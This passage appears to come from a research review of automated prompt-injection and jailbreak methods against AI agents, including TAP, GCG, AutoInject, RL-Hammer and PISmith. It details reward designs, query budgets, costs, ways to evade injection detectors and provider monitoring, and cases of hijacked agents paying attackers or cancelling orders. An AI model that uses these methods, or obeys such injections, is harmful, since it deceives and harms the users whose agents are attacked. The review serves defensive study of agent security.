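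GPT-5-mini was a weak attacker partly because it often refused to write attacks. At first, about 47% of its searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal. The researchers cut this to about 23% by revising its instructions and having the evaluator give refusals the lowest scores. Some of GPT-5-mini's properly formatted injections warned the agent that it was under attack. GPT-5 refused less often. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker for PAIR (69% success on Vicuna) than the open model Mixtral (88%). They suspected that this was due to GPT-3.5's safety training and the difficulty of getting it to follow the required format.

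### The judge and the cost

TAP's evaluator was also unreliable on Qwen, where only 52% of the injections it approved worked. In Hofer's data, it approved 96% of the injections that the searches returned, so its approval gave almost no information about which ones would work. A search stops when the evaluator approves an injection, so many searches stopped with one that failed. A stricter evaluator would make searches longer but might well raise TAP's success rate on Qwen above 45%.

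The evaluator never rejected a working injection among the final texts the searches returned, but the check did not cover earlier rounds. If the evaluator gave a working injection a low score in one of those rounds, the search would have discarded it and the error would have gone unnoticed.

Despite these flaws, TAP was faster. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours on average, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Universal TAP took 2.4 hours and universal GCG took 21.9 hours. Universal GCG has to test each candidate on all 18 training pairs, which can add up to 3.7 million evaluations.

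Besides taking hours, TAP requires paid calls to commercial models. Hofer reports that one universal search on GPT-5 ran to the end and failed after 105 candidates and 7,665 calls. The total matches two trials of every candidate on every training pair, with 3,780 calls to the agent and as many to the evaluator, plus 105 to the attacker model. That is far more than PAIR's 90 calls per jailbreak, although a universal text can be reused. A provider monitoring the account could notice an injection in any of the 3,780 agent calls.

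Searches on Qwen usually stopped early, but those on GPT-5 almost always used the whole budget. Hofer suggests that a larger search might do better on resistant models, so the 4.7% may not be the most that TAP could achieve.

### What worked on GPT-5, and its clarifying questions

The commanding injections that worked on Qwen mostly failed on GPT-5, which ignored them and continued with the user's task. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fit in with that task. Some looked like the document the user had asked about, such as a bill that included the attacker's payment details. Others presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to take before finishing its work, such as deleting a file to unlock a calendar.

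Hofer and colleagues point out that a filter could look for commands to override the user, but that the second kind of injection resembles the data an agent normally reads. For example, many users want an agent to carry out a request to pay a bill to the account printed on it.

Many attacks on GPT-5 also failed because, after starting to act on an injection, it asked for more details, even when the injection told it not to ask questions. An attacker who has planted text in a document isn't in the conversation and can't answer. The agent stops before completing the injected task, so AgentDojo counts the run as a failed attack.

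An agent that pauses to ask for confirmation hasn't clearly resisted the attack. Hofer notes that GPT-5 was following the injected instruction in these cases and had merely paused. With the fake bill, it remarked that the account number didn't look standard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details in its plan. Whether the payment went through would depend on how carefully the user read the request, so the 4.7% leaves out any hijacks that would have succeeded only if a careless user approved them. Hofer recommends that developers consider mandatory confirmation for sensitive operations, which would make this protection depend less on whether the model happens to ask.

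### Whether the gradient helped

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picked its replacement tokens at random and kept everything else the same. On the Slack and office tasks with Qwen, random proposals succeeded in about 33% of runs and gradient-based proposals in about 25%. At least one injection worked on about 67% of pairs with random proposals and 50% with gradient-based ones. Loss fell along nearly identical curves in both versions. The gradient gave no visible advantage, but both methods vary too much between runs for this to be good evidence that random proposals are better.

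Nurlanov and colleagues had found nearly the same for chatbot jailbreaks, but in *Claudini*'s comparison, GCG had a large advantage when the model had to produce an exact random string. Hofer and colleagues used an easier target, a plain sentence of agreement, which many different token sequences can presumably elicit. When the target was instead the exact tool call, success on their reduced set of tasks fell from about 13% to 5%. They compared random and gradient proposals only with the plain sentence, so gradients might still help an attacker who needs exact output.

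The version with random proposals still needs the agent's output probabilities to compute each candidate's loss, so an attacker who gets only text can't run it either.

### GCG's injections on other models

To test transfer, the researchers took injections that GCG had made on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and included only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

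| Target model (% of runs) | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Single-task GCG scores 61.3% on its own source model here, but only 23.0% in the main results, because the injections here were selected. The selection is fair because an attacker can test injections on a private copy of Qwen and discard the failures, but it favours tasks on which GCG works. If injections that fail on the source model also fail on every other model, the single-task rate on Qwen3-32B over all 80 pairs would be about 9% instead of 25%.

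The universal injections transferred better to Qwen3-32B, keeping about three quarters of their success rate, while the single-task injections kept about 40%. A text that has to work on 18 tasks can't rely as much on the quirks of one prompt, which might also make it less dependent on one model, but this is a guess because there were only four universal texts.

The transfer test also lacks a baseline that uses the plain instruction without the 30 optimised tokens. Every GCG injection states the attacker's goal in ordinary words, and on some tasks those words alone hijacked Qwen3-4B a fifth or a quarter of the time. They could also account for some of the success on the larger Qwen models and perhaps all of the 7.7% on Gemini.

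### What follows about transfer and access

GCG injections optimised on one four-billion-parameter model almost never worked on the 2025 GPT and Claude models that Hofer and colleagues tested. They conclude that injections optimised on small open models don't transfer to frontier models, and that having only black-box access to the target remains a meaningful barrier. These conclusions are broader than their data support.

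A different source might do better, and the researchers say themselves that optimising over several source models at once could increase transfer. Newer work on other tasks gives some reason to expect this:

- *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) used a single source, Yi-1.5-9B, for chatbot jailbreaks. Plain GCG suffixes from it succeeded on 42.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a search that kept a wider range of suffixes raised this to 61%. The best result on the same model in the agent test was 7.7%.
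- *NeuronFuzz* (2026) searched for jailbreak templates with signals from inside open models. Using Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B together gave better transfer than either one alone, with 68% success on Qwen3.6-35B and 57% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding a third source cut these to 29% and 14%, even with a longer search, apparently because the sources pulled it in different directions.
- *InjecMEM* (2026), an attack on the memory of agents, has two joint versions of GCG. One is for models that share a tokeniser. It takes the gradient from each model in turn and keeps the candidate with the lowest combined loss. The other works across different tokenisers.

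The first two count harmful chatbot replies, which are easier to get than a correct tool call, so their percentages don't carry over to agents. But both are evidence against treating the boundary between model families as a fixed obstacle.

On GPT-5, TAP reached 4.7% and GCG stayed under 1%, but TAP had two advantages. It could query GPT-5 thousands of times and revise its text after each response, while GCG's injections had not been tested on it beforehand. TAP also used GPT-5 to write its injections, while GCG could only add tokens around a plain statement of the goal. Either advantage could explain the difference, so the comparison is weaker evidence about access than it may seem.

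Running the injections that TAP developed on Qwen against GPT-5, without further queries, would help to show whether TAP's success depends on GPT-5's responses or mainly on how the injections are written. Hofer and colleagues report this kind of transfer only for GCG. In Chao and colleagues' chatbot tests, prompts that PAIR wrote with a language model sometimes transferred much better than GCG's. PAIR's successful prompts for Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time and GCG's 4%, though on GPT-3.5 the two were about equal (52% and 57%). But the commanding style that was enough for Qwen mostly failed on GPT-5, so TAP's transferred injections might do badly. If their success rate came close to 4.7%, query access would add little for an attacker whose language model writes good injections. If it stayed near zero, that would suggest TAP needs GPT-5's responses to succeed.

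In the reverse experiment, GPT-5 would write the injection, and GCG or a random search would then adjust a few tokens in it. Hofer proposes this combination for future work. Andriushchenko and colleagues' jailbreaks, which added a random search to a handwritten template, suggest it could be strong against open models. The combined attack would still need output probabilities, so on GPT-5 it would again depend on transfer.

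TAP hijacked a GPT-5 agent at least once on 30% of the task pairs, using only the agent's text and tool calls. GCG could not run directly on GPT-5, which withholds gradients and probabilities, but it was weaker than TAP even on Qwen, where it had the access it needed.

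## Searching when only text or an outcome comes back

Suppose one prompt makes a model misbehave 0.1% of the time and another does so 1% of the time. An attacker who tries each once has a 99% chance of getting two refusals, which look the same. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the better prompt, the attacker has to send it about 300 times, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The worse prompt has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, so the attacker could still rank them wrongly.

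A search compares prompts hundreds of times. With log-probabilities, each comparison takes one call per prompt. Without them, an attacker can try many times or find a substitute for the missing score. TAP uses a grade from a second model that reads the agent's replies. Other methods have the target compare two prompts, train an attack model on its own rare successes, or take a score from another model or another part of the provider's interface.

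### Trying again

An attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown success probability θ. If θ varies from request to request, the share of requests broken within N attempts is:

ASR(N) = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ᴺ

Because θ varies between requests, a tester can't use the average success rate of single tries to work out how often an attacker would succeed with many. In an invented example, half of the requests have a θ of 10% and the other half 0.1%, so a single try succeeds about 5% of the time. A hundred tries at each request would break nearly all of the first half but only about a tenth of the second, or about 55% in total. If every request had a θ of 5%, a hundred tries would break 99% of them.

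*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tried many versions of each request with random changes to the characters. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of versions, N, roughly following the power law −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, which the researchers used to forecast results with only a tenth of the samples. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, so forecasts for much larger N are uncertain.

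The attempts also have to differ from each other. If the attacker sends the same text and the model gives the same answer every time, a hundred attempts are no more useful than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of N.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged requests to a model many times. Every request appeared to succeed when they checked only for refusal phrases, but the rate fell to 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal check by hand. Even 42% is high for an attack that only repeats the request, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

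### Asking the target to compare

Simply retrying discards what the attacker could have learned from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier, recovers some of that information by asking the target about its own behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to rate how likely a prompt is to work, from 1 to 100, fails as a guide for a search, though it is the obvious question to ask. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images, because they could check its answers against its real scores. While a search gradually altered a picture to stop the model recognising the dog in it, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 0, 5 or 95. A search can't use such ratings because most useful changes are too small to change them.

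The model did much better when asked which of two pictures was closer to the attacker's goal. It wrongly preferred the new picture only when the two were nearly equal. Its more common error was missing a real improvement, which only slows the search because the attacker discards a useful change and tries another.

For text, the search works as follows:

1. Start with a forbidden request or an injection, followed by a suffix.
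2. Replace a random stretch of the suffix with random tokens.
3. Ask the target which of the two versions is more likely to get the result the attacker wants.
4. Keep the version it picks, check whether it works, and repeat.

This is close to Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, but it uses a one-word answer instead of the log-probability of "Sure". The table gives success rates for injections. Zhang and colleagues counted an injection as successful when the model called the attacker's function. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

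| Injection success (%) | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 42.1 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Search with log-probabilities | 61.4 | 85.7 | 76.8 | not available | not available |
| Search with comparisons | 75.0 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 55.4 | 62.5 |

On GPT-4o, the two searches differed by one case out of 56, so withholding log-probabilities would have given that model almost no protection in this test. On the Claude models, which never returned log-probabilities, comparisons roughly doubled the success rate.

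With 56 cases, though, only large differences mean much. The cases combine four user tasks, such as summarising a document or reviewing a résumé, with 14 injections, and are simpler than AgentDojo's usual multi-step tasks. The researchers also adjusted the wording of the injections for each model and gave two of the models a protective system message, so the columns aren't comparable.

A more serious problem is that the table has no row for an attacker who makes the same random changes and tries the results without asking for comparisons. The first row gives the success of the starting text, while the search tests many variants. Some of the gain must come from more tries, and the table doesn't show how much.

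For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues started from the templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had written for particular models, and allowed 200 queries per request. On 50 requests to GPT-4.1 mini, searching by comparisons succeeded 98% of the time, against 56% for log-probabilities. They suggest this is because pushing a model towards "Sure" may trigger its safety training, while a question about two prompts looks harmless. But the search needed only 4.9 queries on average for that model and 6.1 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the template probably accounts for most of the success. On Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the search took 79 queries on average and succeeded on only 40% of requests.

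The search also fails when the target refuses to compare jailbreak prompts, as GPT-4o-mini consistently did. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse such comparisons and monitoring for long series of similar queries. They warn that a blanket refusal would hurt people who have good reasons to ask a model how confident it is.

They also argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The results for the Qwen image models fit this argument. The attack succeeded on 5% of pictures with the 3-billion-parameter model, which always picked the first option, 21% with the 7-billion one and 47% with the 72-billion one. The Claude results don't fit, because Claude Opus 4 misread 26% of pictures while the smaller, older Claude Haiku 3.5 misread 46%. A more capable model may give the attacker better answers but still be harder to break.

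The method requires a conversation with the model, so an attacker who can only plant an email in a company's inbox would first have to practice using their own account.

### AutoInject: learning from successes and comparisons

Chen and colleagues released an attack called AutoInject in February 2026 and revised the paper in June. AutoInject uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections, using comparisons from a separate model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely.

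AutoInject's writer is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. For one pair of user task and malicious task, it writes eight suffixes of up to 30 tokens. The program adds each suffix to a handwritten injection, runs the agent on it, and computes a reward:

R = 0.7 × (agent hijacked) + 0.3 × (user's task completed) + γ × (comparison)

The first two terms are 0 or 1. The comparison is the probability, according to a feedback model (usually GPT-4o-mini), that the new suffix is better than the best one so far. Its weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 as the search uses up its budget. A good comparison can therefore count for slightly more than an actual hijacking, but only early in the search.

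Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each suffix against the others in its group:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Suppose all four suffixes in a group fail, and the user's task fails too. Without the comparison, every reward is 0 and the writer learns nothing. If the feedback model scores the suffixes 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and γ is 0.8, the rewards are 0.16, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.72, and the advantages are about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce suffixes like the fourth, even though all four failed.

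The comparison uses log-probabilities from the feedback model, not the target. An attacker can choose any feedback model that returns them, including an open one run on their own computer, so the target's provider can't block this by withholding the target's log-probabilities. The drawback is that the feedback model has no access to the target's internals, so it can only estimate which suffix is more likely to work.

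Chen and colleagues tested what each part adds on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Version (% of banking pairs hijacked) | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7 | 36.6 |
| Without the comparison | 95.1 | 25.0 |
| Without training the writer | 88.3 | 19.4 |
| Without either | 90.5 | 17.4 |

The last version samples many suffixes from the untrained writer and keeps the best. That was nearly enough on GPT-4.1-nano, so repeated tries with a good handwritten injection explain most of the result there. On GPT-5-nano, the comparison alone added two points, or three task pairs, and training alone added about eight, but together they added 19. This makes sense, because the comparison's finer score helps little without training, and successes alone provide little training signal.

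### How well AutoInject works

The results in the next table cover all 949 task pairs in AgentDojo, except those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cover only 144 banking pairs and come from a service that added its own filter. The middle column shows a random search, which uses AutoInject's reward but changes tokens at random instead of training a model to write the attack.

| Task pairs hijacked (%) | Best handwritten template | Random search | AutoInject |
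|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 4.8 | 11.5 |

AutoInject gets up to 260 tries at each pair, and a pair apparently counts as hijacked if any of them works, while a template gets only one try. The random search is a fairer comparison because it gets the same number of tries as AutoInject. AutoInject beats it by a small margin on the two GPT-4 models and a large one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5-nano, about half of the hijacked pairs came from banking, which makes up 15% of the benchmark.

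The attack also broke 7 of 32 difficult pairs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model Meta trained to resist injections, while the best template broke one. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped the attack because it kept asking for clarification before acting, as GPT-5 did in Hofer's tests. AgentDojo can't handle these requests for clarification.

On the 80 task pairs from Hofer and colleagues' study, AutoInject scored 42.5% against Qwen3-4B, which Chen and colleagues compare with 23.0% for GCG and 36.6% for TAP. But TAP scored 36.6% with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, and it reached 44.6% with GPT-5. The GCG and TAP figures are also averages over single runs, which makes them lower than the share of pairs on which the attack succeeded at least once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AutoInject is stronger than TAP, though it is impressive that AutoInject came close using a model of 1.5 billion parameters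 to write its attacks.

A similar caution applies to the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used, in which a language model repeatedly varies the best attacks so far. Chen and colleagues' version hijacked 13.9% of the banking pairs on GPT-5-nano, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. To make the comparison fair, they gave the search the same tiny model for writing attacks and 260 tries. The original search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and had 800 tries and access to the target's full output.

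GPT-5-nano completed the user's task in 90% of cases under attack, compared with 80% without an attack, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 75% to 99%. Chen and colleagues attribute these increases to the reward for completing the user's task, but their counting method is probably a bigger reason. If no attempt hijacks the agent, the pair counts as a success for the user when the agent completes the task, and an agent with up to 260 chances will complete more tasks than an agent with one.

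### Reusing AutoInject's suffixes

The 260 tries require the attacker to see whether the agent succeeds or fails, and the full reward also requires knowing whether the user got what they wanted. Both are easy to see in a test run but not in someone else's deployment. Chen and colleagues therefore trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano with five banking pairs and reused them on other models. In one test, they kept the attacker's goal the same across 16 banking tasks, and in the other, they used eight pairs from all four domains, with different goals.

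| Target | Hijacked, same goal (%) | Hijacked, mixed pairs (%) | User's task completed on mixed pairs, without → with attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 48.3 | 75.0 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9 | 20.0 | 50.0 → 24.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 15.0 | 50.0 → 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 55.8 | 50.0 → 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano (the source) | not reported | 10.0 | 75.0 → 40.8 |

The suffixes worked on GPT-4o-mini in both tests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they almost never worked with the fixed goal but worked more than half the time on the mixed pairs, which should have been harder. Eight pairs are too few to explain this difference, since one or two easy pairs could account for much of it.

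The last column matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a user whose agent ignores the request is likely to look into it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent almost stopped doing what its user had asked. With the fixed goal, the agents kept completing user tasks at close to their normal rate on most models.

Some of the suffixes were nonsense phrases that recurred across many pairs. The most successful one worked on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the handwritten injection before the suffix appears to be an AgentDojo template that succeeded on about 224 pairs without a suffix, so those 70 successes are weak evidence that the phrase has any effect.

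### RL-Hammer: an easy target next to a hard one

AutoInject starts a new search for each task pair. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one attack model to write injections for any goal. Its method, RL-Hammer, also uses GRPO, with Llama-3.1-8B as the attack model. An injection earns a reward only if the target makes the right tool call with the right arguments.

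Training directly against a well-defended model failed because nearly every reward was 0. Training on an easy model first didn't help either, because the model writing the injections learned tricks that worked only there. But partway through that training, it sometimes produced an injection that worked on both. Wen and colleagues therefore trained against both models at once, with partial reward for breaking one and more for breaking both, so that the injection writer could keep learning from its successes on the easy model.

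The RL-Hammer tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. Each attacker in the table trained against Llama-3.1-8B as the easy model, plus the model named in its row.

| Attacker trained on (% success) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
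| GPT-4o | 98 | 1 | 56 | 38 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63 | 72 | 18 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 92 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 77 |

No RL-Hammer attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded against it more than 1% of the time, including one trained on GPT-5-mini. The attacker trained on GPT-5 reached 72%. Hofer and colleagues' results had left open whether an attacker needs GPT-5's own responses or only needs to write well. For RL-Hammer, at least, access to the target's behaviour, without output probabilities, accounted for nearly all of the attacker's success.

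AgentDojo was harder for RL-Hammer, which succeeded on 51% of test cases with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are high relative to how often the agents completed the malicious tasks when the researchers gave them as ordinary user requests, which was only 63% and 40%, respectively.

A training run with 310 goals, eight attempts at each and 40 passes through the data makes about 99,000 attempts on each target model. Wen and colleagues name the large number of queries as the main limitation and say it could lead a provider to detect and ban the attacker.

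The query budget also affects comparisons with later methods. In Chen and colleagues' transfer tests, AutoInject beat RL-Hammer by 45.0% to 22.9% on GPT-4o-mini with the fixed goal, and by wider margins on some of the mixed pairs. But they trained RL-Hammer with only 3,900 queries, about 4% of what its original settings imply. AutoInject needed at most 260 queries per suffix, so it does more with a small budget, but the test doesn't show which attack is stronger with a large one.

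### PISmith: success and failure only

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used neither the comparison nor the easy model in *PISmith*. Their attack model learns only from whether each injection worked, and they changed GRPO to cope with how rarely injections succeed.

They found two reasons why ordinary GRPO fails. After a few lucky successes, the writer starts producing near-copies of them and stops exploring. PISmith counters this by rewarding variety whenever the writer's output becomes too uniform, and by increasing that reward while successes are scarce. The other problem is that a success teaches more than a failure, because it reveals a weakness, but ordinary GRPO gives the failures in a group as much total weight as the successes. PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by:

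1 + 4 × (0.5 − s) / 0.5

where s is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. The multiplier stays at 1 once s reaches 0.5. In a group of 15 with one success, s is about 0.07 and the success counts about 4.5 times as much as usual. If all 15 fail, there is still nothing to learn, which is why the variety matters.

Yin and colleagues tested both changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of Meta's injection-resistant model, with 13 sets of questions and documents that didn't involve tools. Ordinary GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Adding only the extra weight for successes raised that to 9%, adding only the variety raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. RL-Hammer, with the same writer and training examples, reached 48%.

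On AgentDojo, PISmith hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 62% of single attempts and GPT-5-nano in 24%. With ten attempts per case, it broke 78% and 38% of cases. More varied training tasks raised the GPT-5-nano figures to 52% and 75%. These success rates may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark, since PISmith trained on half of the malicious tasks in the office domain and the researchers then tested it on the full benchmark. The attack model's instructions also described what a persuasive injection should do, so it didn't have to discover everything itself.

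Yin and colleagues report that PISmith needs fewer queries than search by a language model. Across 1,700 cases in the tests without tools, it used 32,000 queries to the target, compared with 47,000 for RL-Hammer, 74,460 for PAIR and 82,110 for TAP. This advantage depends on the number of cases, because PISmith uses 15,000 queries for training and then ten per case, while TAP uses about 48 per case and none for training. Below roughly 390 cases, TAP needs fewer queries. An attacker hijacking one agent once would need about 48 queries with TAP and 15,010 with PISmith, unless they could get a trained attack model from someone else.

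| Method | What replaces the missing score | Attempts on the target |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | Outcome, plus a comparison by a separate model | Up to 260 per task pair |
| RL-Hammer | Outcome on the target and on an easier model | About 99,000 for one training run |
| PISmith | Outcome only, with extra weight on rare successes | 15,000 for training, then one per injection |

Providers have begun to train such attackers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model that sends a prompt, observes how the target responds, and tries again. OpenAI trained it against a group of models that were simultaneously learning to resist it. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt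 injections.

That is a very low rate, but the model had trained against this particular attacker, and a new attacker might find other weaknesses. Even at 0.05% per try, an attacker would need about 6,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is fewer than RL-Hammer makes in training.

### Borrowed and leaked scores

An attacker can also score prompts with an open model. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, use an open model's activations to estimate how close that model is to refusing a prompt. Their attack, TriageFuzz, uses the estimates to find the words that trigger refusals, rewrites those words, and sends the target only the most promising versions. With 25 queries per request, it succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

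TriageFuzz relies on different models tending to refuse the same prompts. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was close to 0.9, but the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones, and any two models that can tell those apart will largely agree. TriageFuzz needs models to agree on which of two wordings of the same harmful request is closer to acceptable, and the correlation doesn't test that.

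Sometimes another part of the provider's service reveals the missing score. *Fun-tuning* (2025) attacked Gemini models through Google's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The service reported the training loss, which is nearly the same quantity that GCG minimises. The attack submitted candidate injections as training examples and used the reported loss as a stand-in for the log-probabilities that the ordinary interface withheld. Like prefilling on Claude, fine-tuning was an ordinary feature that happened to undo the protection of withholding them.

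In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack could get past safety filters from Anthropic and OpenAI using only feedback on whether each input was flagged. The attack took about 660,000 queries for Anthropic's filters and about 800,000 for OpenAI's.

### What withholding probabilities buys a defender

Withholding probabilities makes an attack slower and more visible but doesn't prevent it. Unless an attack developed on another model also works on the target, the attacker has to send their failed attempts to the provider.

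Most of these attacks add little cost. At the earlier illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, AutoInject's full 260 attempts would cost $52 if each attempt took four model calls of 10,000 tokens. An RL-Hammer run with one such call per attempt would cost about $5,000, which is a lot for a prankster but not for a criminal group that expects to steal more. AISI's two attacks cost about $330 and $210.

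As with GCG, the risk of detection is a bigger obstacle. AutoInject sends the same handwritten injection up to 260 times with different endings, and the comparison method sends pairs of nearly identical prompts. AISI ran its OpenAI test on accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

Once the search is over, the attack is much harder to spot. In Wen and colleagues' tests, two detectors trained to recognise prompt injections caught 16% and 17% of RL-Hammer's injections, compared with 80% and 100% of GCG's. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, caught 85% of RL-Hammer's. After Wen and colleagues added the judge's verdict to the training reward, none of the detectors caught any, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. So an attacker who can't use GCG may produce text that is harder to filter.

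The model provider may therefore see much more of an attack than the agent's owner does. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red attacked an agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then used those attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker who rehearsed like this would leave hundreds of failed attempts in the model provider's logs, but the agent's owner might see only the one that worked.

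## Human attackers compared with automated ones

A person attacking an agent by hand doesn't need gradients or output probabilities. They read what the agent did, guess why the attack failed, and try something else. If people with text-only access can break agents that automated attacks can't, then a test that relies on automated attacks will make those agents look safer than they are.

Early research of this kind targeted image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recount that simple gradient algorithms broke those classifiers' defences far more effectively than any person could, and that researchers approached language models in the same way. But Nasr and colleagues considered gradient methods unreliable for language models, partly because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. In October 2025, human experts were still routinely finding attacks where automated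 methods had failed.

### What people do well

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for human attackers. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, without the user noticing anything.

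A human attacker can see that sorting mail is the assistant's job, so marking a message as read won't look strange if there is a reason for it. The attacker can invent a reason, such as a notice that the deadline has moved. If the assistant mentions the notice to the user, the attacker can adjust the story so that there is nothing to mention. If the assistant ignores the notice, the attacker can try a different story.

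GCG can't switch from one cover story to another, because it only changes tokens around a fixed request. Switching would mean changing dozens of tokens, and most of the texts in between would make no sense and score badly.

Automated search using a language model can generate cover stories, as TAP did against GPT-5, but it has been weaker at changing its approach. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and OpenAI found that attack models trained against a single opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In the contest, participants' successful attacks on each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts. That count isn't quite comparable, because participants could raise it by repeating a trick that already worked.

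Automated attackers also benefit from reading the replies to their failed attacks. OpenAI gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries, and the model succeeded more often when it saw each result before writing the next attack than when it made independent attempts, especially with many queries.

### People in conversation with chatbots, 2024

An early comparison of human and automated attacks came from Scale AI in 2024. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to jailbreak versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. The testers used an ordinary chat window, so they couldn't see output probabilities or write the start of the model's reply. Up to three people tried each of 240 forbidden requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request.

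The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, GCG and AutoPrompt. GCG and AutoPrompt had full access to the weights. On the three versions that the researchers could test both ways, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of the requests, while at least one of the six automated attacks succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%, respectively.

People who saw only the model's text did much better than programs with full access to the model. But the people could hold a conversation, while every program had to succeed in a single message and ran with default settings. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. One of their tactics was to ask a series of questions that each looked harmless but together amounted to the forbidden request.

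The study is therefore good evidence that single-message tests miss serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show that people are better attackers than programs with the same opportunities. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They also say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

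In most indirect injections, the attacker can't reply to the agent and so also loses the advantage of conversation. The jailbreak results are therefore weak evidence about that kind of attack.

### People and a search program on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025. They held an online contest in which over 500 participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks. Some of the agents had extra defences that the participants weren't told about. In 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence, the researchers had also run their evolutionary search.

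At least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated methods don't yet reliably find every weakness.

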